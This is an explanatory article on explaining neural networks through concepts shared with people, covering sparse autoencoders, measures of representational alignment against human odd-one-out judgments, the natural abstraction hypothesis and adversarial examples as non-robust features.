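# Explaining neural networks through concepts they share with people

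## What it means to explain a network in shared terms

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the rules it follows, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until most outputs are right. No one can understand the network just by reading these numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a network produces the outputs it does.

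One way to explain a neural network is to look for concepts that it shares with people. For example, if a network sorts photographs partly by whether they show an animal, then "it detected an animal" can be a short and true account of what happened inside it. That account would be false, however sensible it sounded, if the network sorted the photographs by something else.

### Representations, features and concepts

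When a photograph enters a network, each layer computes a new list of numbers, called its activations, from the list before it. A vision transformer, a common design for image networks, cuts the photograph into small patches and keeps a separate list for each patch. In ViT-B, a widely used version, each list has 768 numbers.

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes it. The word also applies to people, since brains encode what they see too. A list of 768 numbers gives a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so we can think of a representation as a position on a map. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), a Google DeepMind article, describes how image networks place similar items, such as two sheep, close together on this map, and a sheep and a cake far apart.

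The network's standard of similarity need not be ours, though. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) found that a ViT-B with ordinary training placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures shared texture, colour or background. People group lizards with other animals. If a sorting program has one photograph of a lizard as its only example of an animal, and judges new photographs by their distance from it on the network's map, it may accept a fern as an animal and reject a dog.

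There are other cases like the lizard. Lampinen and Greff show a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most of the networks pick the cat, based on background colour and texture. The same networks can be excellent at narrow distinctions. A system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car may still fail to represent what a car has in common with an airplane.

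A feature is a direction, unit or learned component in the activations that responds to some property of the input. A unit is a single activation, and a direction is a weighted sum of many activations, whose value rises when they shift a particular way. A network that gives lizards and ferns similar activations might have a feature whose value is high for anything green and finely textured. No English word names that property, and nothing in ordinary training requires features to match words.

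Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, asks instead what concepts do. Someone who has learned a concept can tell, fairly competently, which things it applies to. They can also use it to solve new problems, as when a child who has learned addition solves sums she has never seen before. Both abilities come in degrees, since the same child may add positive numbers well and struggle with negative ones. A concept is therefore a way of grouping things that its holder can apply to new cases and use in further judgments. For example, people who learn that a lizard is an animal conclude that it eats and that it will die. A network and people share a concept when they apply it to nearly the same cases and it plays a similar role in their judgments.

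### Three conditions

A photo service might tell a user, "The network filed this picture under wildlife because it detected an animal." This is a good explanation only if three things are true.

- Match: the network has a feature that picks out what people's concept of an animal picks out.
- Use: the network relies on that feature in reaching its output.
- Common understanding: the people who read the explanation understand "animal" in the same way.

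Freiesleben requires two things of any part of a model that supposedly represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. An explanation also requires common understanding because it is meant for a reader.

If a feature doesn't match the concept it is named after, the name is wrong. The feature that the service calls "animal" may respond to ferns as well as lizards, and a user who trusts the name will then predict the wrong behaviour for a picture of a fern. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, an image network trained on pictures alone, and found one that responded to Brazilian scenes. But when they searched a large standard collection for the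 photographs that activated the feature most strongly, they found lamps. They found a better candidate in CLIP, a network trained on pictures together with text. It responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The lamps and the Argentine flag are informative because they test whether the feature responds to things other than Brazil, which pictures of Brazil can't show.

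A feature's name can also be slightly wrong. Image transformers mix information from the whole picture, so the patch where a feature is most active may not be what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced one feature back to the patches that caused it to fire. The feature needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, so "roaring face" is a better name for it than "open mouth".

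The use condition fails when a network has an accurate feature for the animal but classifies images by the background. The standard example is a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. Such a network might well have an accurate feature for muzzle shape, but an explanation that cited it would name something real inside the network that had nothing to do with the answer.

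It is hard to say how often this happens. Freiesleben reviews experiments in which researchers had matched individual units of image classifiers to concepts, as many as 37 units to "airplane" in one network, and then removed units to see how accuracy changed. Accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not represent their concepts, and guesses that even with all 37 removed, the network would recognize airplanes nearly as well. But if the 37 units carry overlapping information, removing one of them should reduce accuracy only slightly, even when the network relies on the group.

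In some cases, an experiment clearly shows that a network uses a concept. Stevens and colleagues took a photograph that a CLIP-based classifier had labelled a blue jay and turned down a feature they had named "blue feathers". The label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. We would expect this change if the name were right and the classifier relied on the feature. However, the paper supports its claims with worked examples like this one and doesn't report how often such changes succeed.

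It is also not much help to find a feature that changes the network's output if the researcher can't match it to a human concept. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that knowing a feature is connected to a prediction doesn't show which property the feature represents.

Common understanding is the easiest condition to take for granted. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if even one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so an explanation can rely on a human concept that its reader lacks. A subtler problem arises when the reader knows a word but understands it differently. For example, a reader who doesn't count insects as animals will not understand why the service files beetles under wildlife.

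Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people differ in their understanding of ordinary words. They asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin, half of them about animals and half about politicians. Individuals gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time. Using a statistical model to group people by their answers, the researchers found between 5 and 13 distinct versions of each animal concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people held the same version ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. Participants were largely unaware of these differences. At most levels of actual agreement, they guessed that around two thirds of others would agree with them.

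These numbers are less damaging to shared explanations than they look, because the questions asked which animals resemble which. Two people who disagree about what a penguin is most like will still nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a penguin. An explanation can still work despite that kind of disagreement if it only needs people to apply the word to the same things, but it may fail if it relies on the word's associations. In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues found that people agreed that seals are slippery but split over whether seals are graceful, so a feature named "slippery" would mean much the same to most readers, while one named "graceful" would not.

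### Understandable is not the same as faithful

An explanation can be clear to everyone and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They give the example of a second program that learns from human-written explanations to generate text justifying a model's decisions. Its output will sound like something a person would say, but nothing ensures that it reflects what the model did.

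"It detected an animal" is a convincing explanation when attached to a photograph of a lizard, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the leaves. Because it is so convincing, nobody is likely to check it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is both convincing and unfaithful may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. A reader can also draw the wrong lesson from an explanation that describes the process correctly. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces some failures of explanation to how well the user understands the model's reasoning, rather than to how convincing the explanation is.

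Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure because they cannot directly observe a network's decision process in the form an explanation would give it. They use indirect tests instead, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

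### Two routes to shared terms

Post hoc interpretability starts from a finished network that was trained for performance, without regard to whether people could understand it. Researchers then search its activations for features and name them. This works on existing networks and doesn't reduce their accuracy, but researchers still have to check all three conditions afterwards. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) add in *Concept frustration* that post hoc methods build a simplified stand-in for a complicated model, with no guarantee that it is accurate or complete.

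The standard objection to looking for concepts in individual units is that a single unit tends to respond to several unrelated concepts at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) repeat this objection for language models in *Position*. The most popular way around this problem is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

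It works in two steps. The encoder takes a list of activations x and computes a value for every entry in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Here W and b stand for numbers that training sets, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. In the version that Stevens and colleagues trained on CLIP, 768 activations go in and 24,576 dictionary values come out, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few values that remain:

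$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each dictionary entry corresponds to one column of the decoder matrix, which is a direction in the network's original space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry's value and adds up the results. For a patch of lizard skin, the sum might include a lot of "scales", some "green" and a little "blurred leaves".

Training pushes the autoencoder towards two goals at once, by minimising

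$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the dictionary values, weighted by the number λ. Raising λ forces more values to zero. Another common version keeps only the largest few values and deletes the rest. Peng and colleagues explain that few values are desirable because a whole collection of pictures or texts may span many concepts, while any one picture or sentence contains only a handful. A dictionary that must describe each input with a handful of entries is therefore under some pressure to give each concept its own entry.

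This pressure doesn't guarantee that entries will match human concepts. The formula has no term for them, so an entry for "green and finely textured" can lower the error just as an entry for "animal" can. Parisini and colleagues note that entries still often mix several meanings. A person names an entry afterward by looking at the inputs that drive it highest, or a language model compares those inputs with ones that leave it low and proposes what the high ones have in common. The decoder makes it convenient to test an entry's effect. An experimenter can change that entry alone, decode, add back whatever the reconstruction had missed, and run the rest of the network on the altered activations. The blue jay example used this method to remove the feathers.

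The other approach is to design or train a network to match human concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the network must first predict a list of named human concepts and then compute its answer only from those predictions. Designers can also train a network on people's judgments of similarity until its map of concepts resembles theirs. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained ViT-B this way, lizards moved away from plants and fruits in its map and in among the animals. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to search the network for human concepts, because they are there from the start. But the bottleneck, at least, requires someone to know beforehand which concepts the task needs, and Parisini and colleagues point out that performance suffers when the list omits something that matters.

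Moving the lizards increased representational alignment, the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. In AI, "alignment" more often refers to whether a system pursues what people want it to pursue, which is a different property. A network that separates animals from plants exactly as people do could help a poacher as readily as a park ranger. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* that aligned representations are also neither required for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. They compare two systems to two sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by quite different steps.

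Concept alignment and value alignment may still be connected. What people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that a system that infers people's values from their behaviour can get them systematically wrong if it neglects those concepts. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that models with more human-like representations learn human values more safely and efficiently. In both papers, a system that shares people's concepts still has to learn their values.

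## Measuring how closely a network's representations match people's

To compare a network's representations with a person's, researchers show both the same items, work out which items each treats as similar, and check whether the two patterns of similarity agree. They can't compare the representations number by number because a network's activations and a person's mental representations have no common units.

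The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* sorts this research by its aim. Some studies only measure agreement, some bridge two representations by finding a common space for them, and some increase agreement by changing one of the systems. Most studies involve five choices, each of which can change the result: the items, the two systems, what to record from each, how to turn the recordings into a representation, and which formula produces the score.

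### Choosing the items and asking people

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture go together, since most things shaped like a lizard also have scales. If people sort by shape and a network sorts by texture, they will still sort most of these photographs the same way, so a study that uses only such photographs will overestimate how similar they are. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore recommends using both natural pictures and controlled ones in which such features vary independently. It also describes a study of the language model BERT in which neurons appeared to encode song titles in one collection of text and dates of historical events in another.

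Researchers next collect similarity judgments from people. Numerical ratings of how similar a lizard is to a dog can be hard to compare, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. In a multi-arrangement task, participants instead move pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar the pictures are. This works for a hundred or so pictures but would be impractical for thousands.

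For larger sets, researchers use the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, without having to interpret a rating scale. Each answer shows only that the remaining two pictures are more similar to each other than either is to the third. A lizard and a dog seem alike next to a fern, but if a crocodile replaced the fern, the dog would probably be the odd one out. Averaging over many third pictures gives a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on any one of them.

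The largest collection of such judgments uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object that have everyday English names. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out choices from 12,340 people, which cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three. To fill in the rest, the researchers fitted a model that gives each object a list of numbers, none negative and most close to zero, and predicts that people will pair the two objects whose lists overlap most. The fitted lists had 66 entries, or dimensions, which people could mostly interpret, such as "animal-related" and "colourful". An earlier model, fitted to 1.46 million choices, had 49. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, for example by separating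 "plant-related" from "green".

These dimensions are the best available description of how people represent objects, but they are inferred from people's choices and describe a group rather than any one person.

### Extracting the network's side

Researchers feed the same photographs to the network and record the activations at some layer. Software such as *THINGSvision* automates the recording and offers several definitions of distance. A common choice is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of activations, x_i and x_j, and ignores their lengths:

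$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The choice of layer also affects the score. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that the last layers of image networks matched people's odd-one-out judgments better than earlier layers. For standard classifiers, they scored the last two layers and reported the better result. This is a reasonable way to test whether any layer near the output matches people's judgments, but it slightly inflates the network's score.

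How long people look at a picture can also affect the comparison. People keep refining their interpretation for as long as they look, whereas many image networks process the picture in a single pass. A network may therefore resemble people who glimpsed the picture more than people who studied it.

### Four ways to compare

Suppose people and a network produce these dissimilarities for four items, where 10 means most different. The numbers are invented, but the network makes the same error with lizards as the ViT-B described earlier.

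| Pair | People | Network | People's rank | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard, dog | 2 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| lizard, fern | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| lizard, lime | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| dog, fern | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| dog, lime | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| fern, lime | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) came from neuroscience. The researcher builds a dissimilarity matrix for each system, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes as a square table with the items along both sides and zeros on the diagonal. The score is the correlation between the two tables, counting each pair of items once. According to *Representational geometry*, the method is appealing because the tables refer only to the items, so nobody has to decide which neuron in a brain corresponds to which unit in a network.

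Many researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. With m pairs, no ties, and d the difference between a pair's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

In the example, the squared differences are 16, 9, 9, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 36. So ρ = 1 − 216/210, or about −0.03, which suggests that the two maps are unrelated.

Rank-based RSA ignores how much larger one dissimilarity is than another, as well as information that has little effect on distances. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues gives the hypothetical example of a system that encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and a second system with the proportions reversed. RSA would give the two a very low similarity score, although they represent the same information. A regression that predicts one system's activations from the other's would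 score them as identical. Regression is therefore better for testing whether a network has a concept at all, while RSA is better for measuring how much the concept affects the overall pattern of similarities among the network's representations.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares similarities instead of dissimilarities. Let K be the table of dot products between every two items in one system, and L the same table for the other. Multiplying by the centring matrix H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. Then

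$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\lVert HKH \rVert_F \, \lVert HLH \rVert_F}$$

The numerator multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change CKA. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so a concept that causes only small changes can have little effect on the score, even if the network relies on it.

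If we treat the dissimilarities in the example as squared distances, CKA comes to 0.54. Most of that score comes from the diagonals of the tables, which record only that each item resembles itself, so it is weak evidence of even moderate agreement. One way of estimating CKA sets the diagonals to zero first. Such differences can change scores a lot, so a CKA value means little unless the paper says how it was calculated.

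**Nearest-neighbour overlap** asks whether each item has the same close neighbours in both systems. If N_k(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i, and there are n items, the overlap between systems A and B is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)\rvert}{k}$$

For people, the lizard and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the fern and the lime. In the network, the fern is nearest to both animals and the lizard is nearest to both plants. The overlap is therefore zero with k = 1. It rises to 0.75 with k = 2, but chance alone would give 0.67 on average, because each item has only three possible neighbours. This measure ignores everything outside the neighbourhood, so it could give a perfect score to a network that groups animals and plants correctly but puts the animal group next to the vehicle group.

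**Odd-one-out accuracy** compares choices directly. For each set of three, the researcher finds the pair with the highest similarity in the network and counts the remaining item as the network's choice. If o_t is the person's choice for set t, ô_t the network's, and T the number of sets, the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_t = o_t]$$

where the bold 1 counts a set as one when the choices agree and as zero otherwise. Given the lizard, the dog and the fern, people reject the fern and the network rejects the dog. Of the four possible sets in the example, the two sides agree only on the dog, the fern and the lime, where both reject the dog, so the accuracy is 25%. The measure ignores margins. A network that barely favours the right pair scores as well as one that strongly favours it.

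### Chance and the limits of human agreement

A score needs a baseline, and one way to get it is to shuffle the names of the items while keeping the network's dissimilarities fixed, then recompute the score. Four items allow 24 arrangements, including the original.

| Measure | Score in the example | Average over all arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (rank correlation) | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| CKA | 0.54 | 0.60 |
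| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The CKA of 0.54 is slightly worse than chance. Raw scores can also rise with network size even when agreement doesn't. Four items are far too few for a real study, since even a perfect match would turn up by luck at least once in 24 shuffles.

The other reference point is how well people agree among themselves. As *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, an odd-one-out question has no correct answer. Nearly everyone given a cat, a dog and a candelabra will reject the candelabra, but people will disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. To estimate the effect of this disagreement, the researchers who collected the first THINGS judgments showed each of 1,000 sets to 25 people. They found that no method could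 predict individual answers more than about 67% of the time, because even always guessing the most popular answer would often be wrong. An accuracy of 60% should therefore be compared with a maximum of about 67% rather than 100%.

Hebart and colleagues found similar ceilings of about 68% in the larger collection. But when the same person saw the same three pictures again, their answers matched about 86% of the time. This figure may be too high, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 questions later and some participants may have remembered their answers. Still, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people rather than carelessness. Marti and colleagues saw the same pattern in their questions about finches and penguins. A network could reach the 67% ceiling by matching people as a group and still be a poor match for the person reading its explanations.

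### Which networks matched people best in 2022

Muttenthaler and colleagues used odd-one-out accuracy to test whether networks that were better at classifying images also had more human-like representations. Across a wide range of the image networks available in 2022, they found almost no correlation between odd-one-out accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image classification test (r = 0.099).

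To find out what did matter, they compared networks that differed in only one respect. Odd-one-out accuracy varied considerably with the training objective but little with the architecture, even when networks with different architectures had very different ImageNet accuracies. The number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, made no visible difference. Training data did matter. After the adjustment described below, networks trained on pictures paired with text, or on a very large and varied private collection of labelled images, matched people better than networks trained on ImageNet. The broad pattern also held for two sets of multi-arrangement judgments, so it probably wasn't a quirk of the odd-one-out task.

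The study also included some bridging. The researchers learned a matrix W that stretches and mixes a network's activations so that the resulting similarities predict people's choices. With S_ij = (Wx_i)·(Wx_j), the predicted probability that people pair items a and b out of i, j and k is

$$p(\{a,b\}) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab})}{\exp(S_{ij})+\exp(S_{ik})+\exp(S_{jk})}$$

Training finds the W that makes the answers people gave most probable, with a penalty for large entries. The researchers then tested W on objects held out of training. The networks with the most varied training data reached 60 to 61.5% accuracy, roughly four fifths of the way from chance (33%) to the ceiling (67%).

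This improvement is informative because W can't add anything that the activations lack. If reweighting them brings the lizard closer to the dog, the network had already encoded something that lizards and dogs share but gave it little weight. But a flexible enough transformation can make almost any two representations agree, so the test on new objects matters. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn in their survey that even linear regression can be too flexible. W also improved agreement with both sets of multi-arrangement judgments, which weren't used to fit it.

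### The same choices for different reasons

Like the two sorting algorithms, a network and people could make the same choices by different steps, so perfect odd-one-out accuracy wouldn't prove that their representations match. The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues adds that it is safer to infer a difference from different behaviour. If two systems behave differently, they differ in their representations, in how they turn representations into behaviour, or in both. Odd-one-out accuracy applies one fixed rule to the network's similarities, so consistent disagreement with people is good evidence that the representations differ.

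Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind the choices. They treated VGG-16, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet, as a participant, using its activations for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects to compute its choices for 20 million sets of three. They then applied the same statistical method to these choices and to the 4.7 million human ones, and found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

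Two raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and decided whether the pictures shared a meaning, such as food or technology, or a visual property, such as being round, green or stringy. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while many more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed the two, as in "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same pattern. The visual bias also appeared in a separate check that used a language model's representations of text instead of human raters.

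Many of the network's dimensions looked interpretable and passed several tests. Heat maps of the image regions that drove a dimension usually fitted its label. New images generated to maximize a dimension's value also fitted the label. But Mahner and colleagues found problems when they compared the network's dimensions with the most similar human ones. The network's "animal" dimension also covered cages and mesh. Overall, the correlation between the human and network similarities was 0.55, and people and the network sometimes made the same choice based on different dimensions.

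The comparison has some weaknesses. The network was given 13 photographs of each object and people were shown only one, which could have made visual differences more prominent for the network. Raters also had to judge what a group of pictures had in common, which is partly subjective. But neither problem explains the result for cages. The explanation "it detected an animal" would be wrong for a photograph of an empty cage, and readers could not have learned this from an overall score.

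### From one score to particular concepts

A single score doesn't show which items people and the network disagree about. In the four-item example, the three pairs that include the lizard account for 34 of the 36 points of squared rank difference. Without the lizard, people and the network put the remaining pairs in the same order, and the rank correlation rises from −0.03 to 1. A network could also score high on a large set of items and still lack one concept entirely.

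One remedy is to score each concept separately. Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped the odd-one-out questions by the human dimension that best explained why two of the objects went together. Networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. The networks' ranking also changed from concept to concept. Before any reweighting, networks trained on pictures with text were strong on one of the animal dimensions but among the worst on vehicles.

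The same researchers also used regression to predict each human dimension from a network's activations. For most networks, the regression accounted for over 70% of the variation in the dimensions that mattered most to people's choices, and less for the minor ones. This is direct evidence about particular concepts, but it shows only that the information is present in the activations. The network might spread it over hundreds of units, leaving no single feature to name in an explanation, and might not use it at all.

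Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method that goes further, though for comparing two networks rather than a network and people. They cut pictures into patches, record the first network's activations for them in a table A, and split the table into two smaller ones:

$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of W is a direction in the network's activations, which they treat as a concept, and U records how strongly each patch expresses each concept. This W is unrelated to the reweighting matrix above. They then try to predict each column of U from the second network's activations. If the predictions correlate well with the real values, the second network has the concept too. In one illustration, both networks had a concept for a background of sky, but one represented a blue jay's tail poorly.

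The method then tests whether the difference affects the first network's answer. The researchers replace the first network's values for one concept with those predicted from the second network, then run the rest of the first network. If the answer changes, the first network was relying on something about the concept that the second network lacks. Unlike the four similarity measures, this test addresses the use condition.

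Kondapaneni and colleagues also warn against comparing concepts only by their strongest examples. Two concepts can have the same top pictures but be uncorrelated over all the others. To catch such cases, the method shows the pictures whose predictions were furthest off, whether too high or too low, much as the lamps exposed the false "Brazil" feature.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) argues that "sharing a concept" is ambiguous. Suppose that two networks each have their own sparse autoencoder, whose encoder turns activations into dictionary values. One possible requirement is *translation*: encoding the first network's activations for a picture with the first autoencoder, then decoding the result with the second, should produce the second network's activations for the same picture.

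$$\psi_2^{-1}(\psi_1(x_1)) \approx x_2$$

Another is *concept consistency*, which requires the dictionary values themselves to match, entry by entry:

$$\psi_1(x_1) \approx \psi_2(x_2)$$

Either requirement can apply to each picture or only to the overall distribution. The distributional version is weaker, and entries that represent different concepts can satisfy it. For example, if an "animal" entry in one network and an "indoors" entry in the other are both active for a fifth of all pictures, their distributions could look identical even though the entries respond to different pictures.

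The framework includes a proof that translation and concept consistency are equivalent if each dictionary reconstructs its network's activations perfectly and no two sets of dictionary values decode to the same activations. Sparse autoencoders don't meet the second condition in general, because they have more dictionary entries than there are activations. In experiments, Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for one property didn't reliably produce the other. Matching distributions alone also failed to match individual pictures in real networks, but the method succeeded when it was told which inputs corresponded for as little as 1% of the data.

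An experiment also tested the measure of concept alignment against people's judgments. Participants saw the pictures that most activated an entry in one system and were asked which of two sets of pictures came from the corresponding entry in the other. When the measure rated the entries as well aligned, the odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high as for entries that were good features individually but poorly aligned, and 2.75 times as high as for systems trained without any alignment. The first effect is modest, since it would raise a success rate of 60% to about 69%.

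An explanation that names a concept needs the strictest of these properties, concept consistency for individual pictures. "It detected an animal" describes one feature and one photograph, and it can be false even if the network's activations as a whole translate well into human terms. Testing this is harder between a network and people than between two networks, because nobody can train a sparse autoencoder on a person's concepts. The human data has to come from judgments like those in THINGS, which cover 1,854 objects and are mostly averaged over the people who made them.

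## Whether capable networks come to share human concepts unprompted

If networks come to share people's concepts just by getting better at their tasks, interpretability researchers mainly need good tools for finding those concepts. Otherwise, someone has to build the concepts in. There are serious arguments on both sides and, since 2024, a lot of data. But most of the data is about whether networks agree with one another, and two networks can agree closely while both differ from people.

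### Arguments for convergence

Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suggested that a model's concepts go through stages as the model becomes more capable. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, cautioning that the account was his own interpretation. In this account, the simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With more capability, the concepts become crisp and recognizable. Around human-level performance, models become harder to understand again because their concepts, though still crisp, become alien to people.

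The evidence for this was informal. Olah explained in a comment on a later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, that the idea came from a graph made for a talk in about 2017 and was only a vague intuition, based on impressions of a few image networks. A classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. Large image classifiers are easier again, and InceptionV1 seemed clearer than the earlier AlexNet.

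Olah listed other possible causes. Weak networks may memorize quirks of their training pictures that people have no names for. Stronger networks may also have less superposition, which occurs when a network stores more features than it has units, so that the features overlap. If superposition is the cause, a weak network might have much the same concepts as a strong one, but they would be harder to see. In the same discussion, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the pattern holds for language models, because one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

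John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a more general reason to expect convergence. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world itself favours certain concepts. Most details of a complicated thing X, such as a star, never affect something far away, such as a planet, because noise drowns them out along the way. An abstraction is a summary f(X) that keeps only the information that gets through. The summary depends on X alone, so it is useful for predicting nearly anything far from X. An astronomer who treats a star as a point with a mass can use that summary for every distant planet.

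The hypothesis has three parts. First, for most things in the physical world, such summaries are far smaller than a full description. Second, people's everyday concepts are mostly summaries of this kind. Third, many different kinds of learning system will learn the same summaries, because these depend on the world rather than on the learner.

The concept of an animal is a good candidate for a shared concept. Knowing that a lizard is an animal helps predict far more of what it will do than knowing that it is green and finely textured. A system that has to predict many things about lizards therefore benefits from learning the concept, but a network that only names objects in still photographs may do well enough with texture. The hypothesis can thus account for the image network that placed lizards among plants, but it then makes the weaker prediction that networks will share people's concepts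 if they learn from similar experience.

Wentworth accepts that abstractions depend on data. People who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but would quickly form one if they moved somewhere snowy. In a weaker version of the hypothesis, the world has a limited set of useful abstractions, and different learners pick up different ones. A network might then have concepts that people could learn but haven't.

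### Useful patterns that people can't see

A change too small for people to notice in a photograph can make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and many had treated them as glitches. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes often affect patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label.

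They use "feature" for any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some positive ρ

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

A useful feature is also *robust* if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ from a set Δ of permitted small changes. For some positive γ,

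$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Furriness is a robust feature, because slightly changing the pixels can't make a dog look furless. A faint pattern across the whole picture may be useful but *non-robust*, because a small change can erase or reverse it. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two, because it rewards any feature that helps predict the label.

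To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that each contained mainly one kind of feature. For the robust set, they started with a network that adversarial training had taught to resist such changes. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the layer just before the network's answer, and gave it the original's label. A new network with ordinary training on these pictures classified normal test pictures well and also resisted adversarial changes. When the researchers repeated the procedure starting from an ordinary network, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

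To build the non-robust set, the researchers took a picture, say of a dog, changed it imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, and added it to the training set with the label "cat". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. They made two versions, one in which they chose the new class at random for each picture and one in which every picture of a given class got the same wrong label. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

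| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, consistently wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

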